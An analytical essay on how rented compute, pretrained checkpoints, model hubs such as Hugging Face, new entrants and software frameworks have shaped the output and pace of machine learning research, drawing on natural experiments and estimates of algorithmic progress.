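A public programme such as NAIRR could reveal more about the effect of access to computation than another study of published papers. If NAIRR has more good applications than it can support, it could choose among the closely matched ones by lottery and follow winners and losers for several years. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of the computation, including the projects that the losers had to abandon.

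## Pretrained checkpoints and model hubs: reuse of earlier training

Renting hardware makes computation easier to get, while a pretrained checkpoint reduces how much a researcher needs, because somebody else has already done most of the training. For example, a researcher who wants to sort hospital letters by urgency can download a language model that already handles English and train it a little further on a few thousand letters.

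Transfer learning uses what a model learned from one task to help with another. The long, general stage of training is called pretraining, and the short stage that adjusts the parameters to a new task is called fine-tuning. A variant that uses less compute keeps the parameters fixed and trains a small classifier on the model's outputs.

### What reuse saves

The training computation of a language model follows a simple rule:

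computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic because it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the intermediate results, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token.

A model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, therefore needs 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens needs 6 × 10^16, or 2,000 times fewer. On a chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second, pretraining takes two weeks and fine-tuning takes ten minutes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the reduction depends only on the ratio of pretraining tokens to fine-tuning tokens. If pretraining used 2 trillion tokens, fine-tuning would need 200,000 times fewer operations.

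Google researchers pretrained the larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model, for four days on 16 of the TPU machines that the company rents out, or 1,536 machine-hours. They reported that anyone starting from the finished checkpoint could reproduce their results on particular tasks in at most an hour on one such machine.

But a researcher who pretrained her own model would do it only once and then reuse it. If her project needs ten fine-tuning runs, downloading a model instead cuts the total computation by a factor of about 200, and if it needs a hundred, by about 21. Calendar time shrinks by less. If pretraining takes two weeks and the other work takes 30 days, downloading a model shortens the project from 44 days to 30, a research speedup of 1.5.

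As with Luu's database query, that figure leaves out projects that nobody would have started without the tool. For example, few people who sort hospital letters would have pretrained a language model to do it.

Reuse also reduces the need for labelled examples. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder fine-tuned a language model on 100 labelled texts and matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Pretraining does not always improve the final result, though. Kaiming He and two colleagues showed that year that networks for locating objects in photographs could reach the same accuracy without ImageNet pretraining if they trained for long enough.

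Memory can limit fine-tuning more than arithmetic does. Ordinary fine-tuning often needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its derivative and some running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than a standard H100 GPU has. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021, freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices of additional ones. The frozen model takes only about 14 gigabytes, but the arithmetic falls by no more than a third, since every token still has to pass through the whole network.

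### From ImageNet features to open weights

Researchers first reused trained networks widely for image tasks. In 2013 a group at Berkeley took a network like AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, and fed the outputs of its later layers to simple classifiers for other tasks. This beat specialised methods on several of those tasks. Features that helped tell dog breeds apart evidently helped with other photographs too. Caffe's Model Zoo soon made such networks easy to download.

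Reuse of pretrained models spread to text in 2018 with BERT, which learned by filling in missing words and so needed no labels for pretraining. Users could later apply larger language models to new tasks without fine-tuning, by describing the task in words. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters even if the developer keeps the training data secret.

The kinds of models people download have changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Up to 2022, about 77% of downloads in the paper's detailed sample were of models like BERT, which turn text into numbers for searching or sorting. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33%, while the share for models that write text had risen from 8% to 21%.

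### What a hub adds

A model hub is a site that stores checkpoints in a standard form. Without one, reusing a model could mean finding its authors' web page, installing an old version of their framework and repairing the code. Hugging Face began by distributing two language models, BERT and GPT-2, in PyTorch format, and it now saves users this work in several ways.

Users can search a model hub by the labels attached to each model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, lists labels such as the task, the software library, the date of creation and the number of downloads. Users can then load a model in a line or two of code with a library, usually Hugging Face's own Transformers, which fetches the model by name and rebuilds the network. Each model also has a version history, so researchers can name the exact version they used.

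A licence sets out what researchers may do with a model, but in 2025, 31% of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample were of models with no documented licence.

By the end of 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, according to its autumn report as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). Users added about 2 million of these in the first ten months of the year.

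In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve (Attack of the Fanboy, *Nvidia Spends $13 Billion to Buy AI Model Development Platform*). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. The promise matters because Nvidia sells hardware, and a hub's defaults affect which hardware is easiest to use.

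### How concentrated the use is

Most of the 3 million models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. According to the company's summer 2026 figures, reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) reports that even among the 3,000 most popular models in July 2026, the top 100 received 53% of the group's downloads.

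The exact shares are not very reliable. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, but the summer 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless users deleted a huge number of models, the two counts must follow different rules. Hugging Face (2026) also states that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads, but Longpre and colleagues report that percentage for 2,875 models, which were the top 200 from every week over five years combined.

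Automated downloads also inflate the download counts. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads the same small, outdated model whenever its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues therefore prefer to count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads until late 2022. Concentration then fell as thousands of people adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to their own styles, and the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, reached a combined 14%.

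Counts of adapted models should reflect research activity better than download counts do, but they vary even more. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported 113,000 models adapted from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged with the name is included. Constellation Research (2026) quotes 151,448 from the summer report, and Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these models are not research. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news item on the summer report, attributes 28,531 of the Qwen models to conversions into a single file format that suits home computers, which help people run a model but contain no new finding.

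### Research that becomes cheaper, and research that does not

A checkpoint helps most when the question is about a finished model or about how to change one.

| Kind of research | What a downloaded model saves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Pretraining and many labelled examples | Collecting data and checking the results in use |
| Evaluation (measuring what models can do) | All the training | Designing the tests and running the models |
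| Interpretability (finding out how a trained network works inside) | Usually all the training | Forming and testing explanations |
| Adaptation methods, such as LoRA | Pretraining | Many fine-tuning runs |
| New pretraining methods | A baseline, at best | Training from scratch, with and without the change |
| New architectures | A baseline, at best | Training from scratch, with and without the change |

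A new kind of layer usually cannot reuse old parameters, because those were trained for a different calculation. Researchers who propose a better mixture of training text also have to train a model on it from scratch.

Pythia, a family of language models made for research, includes 154 checkpoints of each model from different points in training, so researchers can study how abilities develop without repeating the runs. Researchers can also copy the parts of an old model that fit a new architecture and continue training from there. This saves computation, but an architecture that works well after conversion may still be hard to train from scratch.

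Open weights also reveal little about how to pretrain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, though it praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing its weights, data and code. In the downloads that Longpre and colleagues sampled, models with available training data accounted for 79% up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025. Without the training data, evaluation is also harder, because nobody outside the company can easily check whether a model that scores highly on a test was trained on the questions.

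Reusing a checkpoint lets researchers skip pretraining, which every project had to start with before checkpoints were available. In the earlier example, one pretraining run takes as much computation as 2,000 fine-tuning runs. Academics with a few chips therefore have a strong reason to choose questions about existing models, which is consistent with the small share of foundation-model papers that deal with initial training. Measures of algorithmic progress mostly count training from scratch, so they might not reflect a large gain in applications or interpretability.

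### Evidence from mice and genes

Wider use of checkpoints does not prove that checkpoints caused more research, because good models attract users, and popular topics attract both good models and users. Better evidence requires a case where access to a research tool changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the tool was.

In biology, for example, the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two kinds of genetically engineered mice in the 1990s. One developed cancer easily, and the other let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont restricted how academics could share the mice and wanted a claim on later commercial discoveries. The US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements in 1998 and 1999 that relaxed these terms for academic research.

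Fiona Murray and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared citations of the papers that introduced these mice with citations of papers about other laboratory mice, before and after the agreements. Growing interest in all mouse research would have raised citations in both groups, so they attributed the additional rise in the first group to openness. Follow-on research increased significantly, and much of the increase came from work in new directions.

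The economist Heidi Williams found a similar pattern in human genes. The company Celera sequenced some genes first and restricted access until a public project had sequenced them again. Those genes later had about 20–30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start. A gene sequence is more like a checkpoint than a mouse is, because copying it costs almost nothing.

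Both studies make it likely that open checkpoints increase the amount of research, but neither provides an estimate that can be applied directly to models. Laboratories with easier access to mice still had to house and breed them, whereas checkpoints are easier to copy, so the effect of open models could be larger. But a researcher who cannot download one language model can usually download another, which would reduce the effect of any single release. Citations can also shift from one mouse to another without any increase in total research, and the same could happen between models. Neither study measured how quickly an individual scientist completed a project.

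A comparable test seems feasible in machine learning. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, delaying the larger ones because it feared misuse. One could count the papers that studied each size before and after its release, and check whether the later papers added to work on the smaller versions or replaced it. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

### Does a shared starting point narrow research?

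When thousands of researchers start from the same few models, they inherit the same choices of training text, languages and architecture. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that the original developers' decisions become everyone else's defaults, and that this problem is worse when use is concentrated in a few models. Frameworks can narrow research by making some designs slow, but shared models can narrow it even when every design runs equally fast, because researchers who want a different starting point have to pay for pretraining.

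Findings about a popular model may also not hold for other models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by about 29 percentage points, but rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21. The improvement evidently came largely from something already in the model. Random rewards often did nothing for models from other families. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have credited the method with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

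In the mouse study, by contrast, easier access led to more varied research. The two claims are compatible, because easy access to checkpoints can lead people to try many more adaptations while fewer of them question how the models were pretrained. Hugging Face reports that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, so the common starting point keeps changing, though the new models may be built on most of the same assumptions.

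Narrowing is a serious risk for research on pretraining and architectures, where using a popular checkpoint takes less compute than trying any alternative. For research on adaptation methods, it is mostly avoidable. Shao and colleagues found the problem with Qwen by repeating their experiments on other open models, which a hub makes easy. In the billion-parameter example, testing a method on a second model family doubles the compute used for fine-tuning, but the total is still a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain one model.

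## More researchers or faster researchers?

Rented chips and downloadable models opened machine learning research to more people, whose papers add to the field's output even if nobody works faster.

### Two ways to triple a field's papers

Individual speed is how much more existing researchers produce in a year because of a tool. Entry is the output of people who would not have worked in the field without the tool, such as students, people who could not afford the equipment, and researchers from other subjects.

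Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each write two papers a year, for a total of 2,000. A new tool then lets 2,500 more people join, and they write 1.6 papers each, which adds 4,000. The field now publishes three times as many papers, although the original researchers still write two each. The total would be the same if nobody had joined and every researcher had become three times as fast.

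In general, if N researchers write q papers each, a tool makes them s times as fast, and M newcomers write r papers each, then

growth in papers = s + (M × r) / (N × q)

which is 1 + 4,000/2,000 = 3 in the example.

We can't infer s from average output per person. In the example, this average falls from 2 papers to 1.7. Even if the tool had also made the original researchers 20% faster, the average would still have fallen to 1.8, because the newcomers write less. Measuring individual speed requires following the same people over time.

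Joint papers complicate the count further. If two researchers who each used to write one paper alone start co-writing both, each name appears on two papers, but the pair still produces two. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière found in 2016 that scientists' names had appeared on more papers in recent decades, but that when each paper was divided among its authors, output per person had not risen since 1900.

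In computer science, most of the growth in papers seems to come from new researchers entering the field. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) examined preprints on arXiv, submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, and DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications. In all three, growth in the number of authors accounted for nearly all the growth in papers. Established researchers may still have become somewhat faster, since newcomers who write few papers would lower the average and hide the gain.

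### The Kinect experiment

The closest thing to an experiment that separates the two effects is the launch of Microsoft's Kinect, a controller for the Xbox console that tracks players' movements in three dimensions. It went on sale on 4 November 2010, and a week later a Spanish student released free software that let other computers use it. Until then, researchers who worked on motion sensing had bought depth cameras for $10,000 to $20,000 or written complicated programs to work out depth from flat images. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of this work itself.

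Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the launch as a natural experiment, because the tool arrived for reasons unrelated to anyone's research plans. They used the publication database of the IEEE, an engineering association, to follow researchers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. Their sample included 12,549 insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 outsiders, who had published only on other subjects before the launch and took up motion sensing afterwards.

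The study compared both groups with researchers who did not work on motion sensing but had similar output, numbers of coauthors and ranges of topics before the launch. For outsiders, it also matched on how closely they were linked to the insiders through past coauthorship. It then used difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect as the change in each group relative to the change among its matched researchers.

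| Group | Papers per year, 2007–2010 | Papers per year, 2011–2014 | Matched researchers, 2007–2010 | Matched researchers, 2011–2014 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.15 | +9% |
| Outsiders | 1.07 | 1.68 | 1.09 | 1.02 | +65% |

The insiders' 9% gain is the better measure of individual speed, and it is small for a tool that automated a core part of their work. The standard error implies a range of about 5% to 12%. Weighting papers by citations gives the same figure, so insiders do not seem to have used the saved time to write fewer but more influential papers. However, many of them also worked on other subjects, where the Kinect was less useful.

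The 65% figure for outsiders is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis identified outsiders by what they published after the launch, which favours people who happened to be productive in those years. Suppose every paper had a 5% chance of involving motion sensing. Someone who wrote one paper would have a 5% chance of counting as an outsider, compared with 40% for someone who wrote ten. The same bias could partly explain why outsiders published 36% more even when their motion-sensing papers were left out. One could estimate the bias by repeating the calculation for a topic that gained no new tool.

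Outsiders also gained 59% more new coauthors each year than the researchers they were matched with. Some of their extra output may therefore come from having their names on more joint papers. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that the Kinect's low price and publicity may explain part of the effect, especially for outsiders.

Furman and Teodoridis used a program to sort abstracts into about 50 topics and found that insiders covered 5% more distinct topics per year and outsiders 43% more. One outsider who had studied sound waves began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants. But people who write more papers usually cover more topics. The total number of topics in all of a person's papers, counting repeats, rose by 8% for insiders and 65% for outsiders, almost exactly in line with their number of papers, so each paper was about as broad as before.

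The Kinect figures also include people who had never published in the database before. The number of new authors with a motion-sensing paper in their first year almost doubled, from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014. Over the same period, the number of new authors in other subjects fell from about 152,000 to 119,000, though the 2014 data are incomplete.

Over the four years after the Kinect's launch, about 10,000 new authors started with motion sensing, compared with 5,100 in the four years before. A 9% gain among researchers already in the field is equivalent to adding about 1,100 people. The increase in new authors was more than four times that, not counting researchers who moved in from other subjects. A new author may have helped with only one paper, and some of the increase might have happened without the Kinect. Even so, newcomers probably added more to the field's output than existing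 researchers did by working faster.

### Who adapted to deep learning, and who left

Deep learning was harder on established researchers, because it replaced many of the methods they knew. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied 5,359 scientists who had published between 2003 and 2012 at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. They tracked the scientists' papers at these conferences until 2022 and scored from 0 to 100 how closely each year's papers resembled the person's own earlier work. A high score means the scientist persisted with familiar topics and methods.

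After 2012, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation difference was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. About four fifths of it remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, so the declining popularity of old topics does not fully explain it. The evidence is weaker when they compare different people. Among 926 matched pairs of scientists, the more persistent ones ranked only about one percentile point lower in citations, which could be due to chance.

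Prolific scientists, and those in large, long-standing teams, changed direction least. They had good reason, because learning new methods takes time they could have spent writing papers. A new tool can therefore reduce its adopters' individual output at first.

The scientists who left these conferences were mostly junior, with few papers and citations. A scientist whose earlier output was one standard deviation higher had less than half the odds of leaving. Sticking to old topics did not predict departure once Bao and colleagues controlled for output and citations.

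The number of scientists in the yearly data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, then recovered to 841 by 2022. Part of the fall comes from the sampling method. First-time authors could join the sample only until 2012, so ordinary turnover would have reduced the numbers in any case. Some scientists also took their work to ICLR, which began in 2013.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether scientists whose work was already close to deep learning did better after 2012. They ranked the scientists by how similar their earlier papers were to typical deep learning papers, then compared the quarter just above the median with the quarter just below.

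| Outcome after 2012 | Just below the median | Just above the median | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.019 |
| Citation rank (0–100) | 48.0 | 49.2 | 0.356 |
| Similarity to own earlier work (0–100) | 36.7 | 37.9 | 0.062 |

Those closer to deep learning published about 10% more papers, perhaps because they had less to learn, but did not receive significantly more citations. Bao and colleagues do not claim that closeness caused the difference, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison is weaker than a regression discontinuity, which compares people on either side of a cut-off where their treatment suddenly changes, such as the pass mark for a scholarship. Nothing changes at the median of this ranking.

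ICML and NeurIPS together accepted roughly six times as many papers in 2022 as in 2012, but fewer of these established scientists published there. Most of the growth must therefore have come from people outside the group.

### What happened after framework releases

The timing of growth in submissions is weak evidence that frameworks brought people into the field. According to *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025), NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. The conference's later counts show much faster growth from 2016.

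| Year | Submissions | Growth in a year | Framework released since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,840 | 10% | None of the major ones |
| 2016 | 2,400 | 31% | TensorFlow |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 35% | PyTorch |
| 2018 | 4,860 | 50% | None of the major ones |
| 2019 | 6,740 | 39% | JAX |

Submissions for the 2015 conference were due in June, five months before Google released TensorFlow, so the acceleration came at about the right time for TensorFlow to have contributed. But DeepMind's AlphaGo also beat a champion Go player in March 2016, companies were hiring heavily, and Theano, Torch and Caffe had already been free for years. The submission counts also include papers by established researchers who were writing more, not just papers by newcomers. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) found almost exponential growth in AI publications over roughly the decade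 after TensorFlow, compared with fairly steady growth in subjects such as theory and computer systems. A general boom in computer science therefore can't explain all of the growth in AI, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the various AI tools and the excitement about AI, because they all arrived together.

In *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) tried to isolate the effect of deep learning by comparing neural network papers with other AI papers before and after 2012. They estimate that deep learning increased publications by 42% in computer vision and 35% in language processing, but by only 4–6% in four other fields. The method assumes that both kinds of paper would otherwise have followed parallel trends, but the trends before 2012 were not parallel in any field but one, so the estimates are unreliable. The study also counts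 papers without showing whether new researchers wrote them.

Rock's *Engineering value* (2022), an economic study of companies, makes the most direct use of a framework's release. It treats the TensorFlow launch as a sudden increase in the supply of deep learning skills, because TensorFlow made those skills much easier to learn. Rock used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to estimate which companies had employees with AI skills, then examined how the market valued those companies. AI skills correlated strongly with market value, and companies whose engineers had more of these skills gained about 4–7% in value from the launch.

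Investors evidently expected these companies to profit from a larger supply of trained people, which is consistent with new researchers entering the field. But a share price can rise because a company expects to pay less for engineers or sell better products, even if research goes no faster. LinkedIn profiles also list the skills people claim to have without showing whether they do research. A better test of entry would count first-time authors on papers that used each framework and compare established authors' output before and after they adopted it.

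### Does entry speed up progress?

More researchers can try more ideas, but how much this helps depends on how obvious the ideas are. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of finding a particular improvement this year. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%. With 300 researchers, the chance is 95%, only one and a half times as high, and on average three people find the same improvement. If the improvement is less obvious and each person has only a 0.01% chance, tripling the number of researchers almost triples the chance that someone finds it, from 1% to 3%.

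Newcomers therefore add most when they try things that established researchers would not. The Kinect outsiders are an encouraging example, because they took motion sensing into subjects such as medicine. Newcomers add less when they follow fashion, as they may have reason to do in machine learning. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers need frequent papers at top conferences to keep their funding. Some duplication is useful, because a second group that gets the same result makes it more credible, but ten groups that rush out the same small improvement add little. Progress per researcher can fall even while the field advances faster.

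Newcomers' work also has to reach other researchers. Machine learning conferences rely on volunteers to review submissions. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* calls the surge in papers the main reason for worse reviews. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post critical of conference reviewing, reports that ICML received more than 33,000 submissions for 2026. The organisers flagged about 800 reviews by people who had used language models after agreeing not to, and rejected around 500 papers by those reviewers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 21% of reviews at a 2025 conference were probably AI-generated.

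Growth alone may do less damage to peer review than these accounts suggest. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same sample of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times, so decisions were already fairly arbitrary in 2014 and did not become noticeably more so as submissions grew more than fivefold. But the second test came before reviewers had capable language models, and conferences have grown much larger since.

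Conferences have started to restrict who can submit and how much. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), ICLR expects more than 60,000 submissions for 2027. It has limited submissions by authors who have never published at a major conference, and capped everyone at 20 papers. The first rule could exclude the outsiders most likely to bring unusual ideas, and the second still lets a well-connected author submit 20 papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes instead that one author of each submission serve as a reviewer, with or without a publication record, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers.

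If each paper in the imaginary field of 1,000 researchers needs three reviews, the original researchers each write six reviews a year. After the number of papers triples, they each write 18 if newcomers do not qualify as reviewers, but everyone writes only about five if newcomers do. At six hours per review, the extra 12 reviews would take each established researcher 72 hours a year, or almost two working weeks. The newcomers would then slow down the existing researchers, unless the conference accepted reviews from less experienced people.

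## Looking for a break in the trend of algorithmic progress

If a new tool made research faster, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance should have started to fall more quickly some time after the tool arrived. Several groups have estimated how fast that requirement fell between 2012 and 2023. All found a rapid fall, but their estimates are too uncertain to show whether frameworks or any other tool changed the pace of progress.

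### What a tool's effect would look like

If the computation needed to reach a certain score halves every 12 months, it falls 32-fold in five years, and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

A tool might cause a one-time drop in the compute requirement. For example, a framework might let researchers work through a backlog of ideas that were previously too laborious to try. Over a few months, the requirement would drop by an extra factor of four, say, and then go back to halving every 12 months.

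A tool might instead make the slope steeper. If researchers permanently find improvements 1.2 times as fast, the requirement halves every 10 months and falls 64-fold in five years.

The slope may also steepen gradually, because people take time to adopt a tool. If adoption spreads evenly over four years, the requirement falls about 49-fold in five years, and the line has no sharp bend. Frameworks probably fit this pattern best, since Theano already had users in the late 2000s and researchers were still switching to PyTorch in 2019.

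### How the pace is estimated

Hernandez and Brown got their 44-fold figure by retraining image classifiers. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a formula to published results. It predicts a classifier's accuracy from its training computation, number of training images and year. If newer classifiers do better than older ones with the same computation and data, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did much the same with more than 200 evaluations of language models.

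| Source | Models | Method | Time for the requirement to halve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to AlexNet's score | 16 months | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | Formula fitted to published results | 9 months | 3.6–25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Formula fitted to published results | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 months |

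The formula for language models starts from a known regularity in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more text shrinks the second. Ho and colleagues treat better algorithms as equivalent to extra parameters and extra text, each growing at a constant rate. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates. If algorithms doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, they would double effective compute every 8. Ho and colleagues could establish only the combined rate from their data, not either rate separately.

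The two estimates for image classifiers differ partly because they use different targets. Progress looks slower with a low target because an old model can reach it with modest extra computation, whereas a high target may be nearly impossible for an old model at any size. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data, the computation needed halved every 7.7 months for classifiers that had to get 60% of images right with a single guess, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.7 months at 88%.

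Better software can also affect these estimates directly. When a paper reports only which chips were used and for how long, Erdil and Besiroglu often assume that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If a better library had raised the true figure to 45%, the model would seem to have used a third less computation than it did, and the difference would count as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded later re-implementations of old models because newer frameworks and libraries might have improved them.

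Each of these headline figures is an average over the whole period, so none of them can show whether the pace changed. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding from their figure that the pace was constant. They assumed a constant rate because they had too few models from the early years to estimate anything more detailed.

### The test of cutoff years

Ho and colleagues tested for a break by letting the pace differ before and after the start of a chosen year, refitting the formula and comparing the two doubling times. They repeated this for every cutoff year from 2016 to 2020.

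Progress was faster after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but say smaller changes remain possible because the test is statistically underpowered, meaning it would often miss a real change.

The agreement between the five results is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five use the same models and changing the cutoff date only moves some of them from one side to the other. Trying five dates also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance.

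By a rough calculation, this test can detect only a large speedup. If a tool made progress 1.2 times faster, the doubling time would fall from 8.4 months to 7.0, and both figures are well inside the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. An estimate from half the data is about 1.4 times as uncertain as one from all of it, and comparing two such estimates multiplies the uncertainty by 1.4 again. The ratio between the later and the earlier pace is therefore about twice as uncertain, on a log scale, as the overall pace. Since the upper end of the interval is 3.2 times the lower end, progress would have to look about 3.2 times faster after the cutoff before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real threshold is probably higher, because each half also covers fewer years, and a slope is harder to measure over a short period.

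As far as this test can tell, frameworks could have doubled the pace of algorithmic progress or left it unchanged.

### PyTorch and the transformer in 2017

The large difference for 2017 may be due to PyTorch, which was released that January and could have sped up research. It may also be due to the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind nearly all current language models, which appeared that June. A cutoff at the start of 2017 puts models that benefited from either one in the later group, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

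A single large invention can make the whole trend after it look steeper. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. If all other improvements together halved the requirement every ten months, both before and after 2017, they would account for 7.2 halvings in the six years to 2023. The transformer's factor of 7.2 adds another 2.8 halvings, for a total of ten, or one about every seven months. Progress would then seem 1.4 times as fast after 2017 as before, even though researchers were finding other improvements at the same rate.

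The transformer doesn't explain the pattern well either. The earliest model in the data with the transformer design that language models now use dates from 2018, so a cutoff at the start of 2018 should show a similar jump, but it doesn't. A lasting benefit from PyTorch should also have appeared at the later cutoffs, when more people were using it. The data contain few models from before 2017, so the large difference may be mostly chance.

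Image classifiers offer a partial check, because researchers in that area also adopted PyTorch but made little use of transformers until about 2020. Among the models that Hernandez and Brown retrained, GoogLeNet from 2014 needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, ShuffleNet from 2017 needed 21 times less, and EfficientNet from 2019 needed 44 times less. By these figures, the computation needed halved every 16 months from 2014 to 2017 and every 22 months from 2017 to 2019, so progress slowed.

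However, MobileNet also came out in 2017 and needed 11 times less computation than AlexNet. If MobileNet represents 2017 instead of ShuffleNet, the computation required halved every 27 months before that year and every 12 months after it, so progress sped up. Because choosing a different model from the same year reverses the result, this series cannot show how PyTorch affected progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

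Another problem would remain even with more data of the same kind. The pace that Ho and colleagues found implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements produced that gain. They trained a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most had made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

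The next experiment compared LSTMs and transformers trained at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the amount of computation.

The benefit of a second improvement also grows with scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. The old way of dividing a computing budget between parameters and text wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones.

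Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to the scale of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between parameters and text | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

On a multiplicative scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. The total corresponds to a halving about every 11 months and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain.

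If these results are right, the slope of the trend doesn't measure how fast researchers find improvements. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the transformer saved more computing each year without anyone improving it. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, developers keep the same modern design and only train larger models. Their algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A steeper line after 2017 could therefore come from larger budgets.

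The same breakdown suggests that a framework could have helped researchers a great deal without visibly changing the trend. Quick experiments should help most with small improvements, which were worth a factor of 2.6 in total. If frameworks doubled the rate at which researchers found these improvements, then without frameworks they would have been worth a factor of 1.6, and the total from all improvements would have been about 2,100 instead of 3,360. The measured pace would have been only 6% slower. This calculation assumes that the transformer would have appeared at the same time without frameworks. If frameworks brought it forward by a year, they mattered much more, but a search for a steeper slope would not reveal that either.

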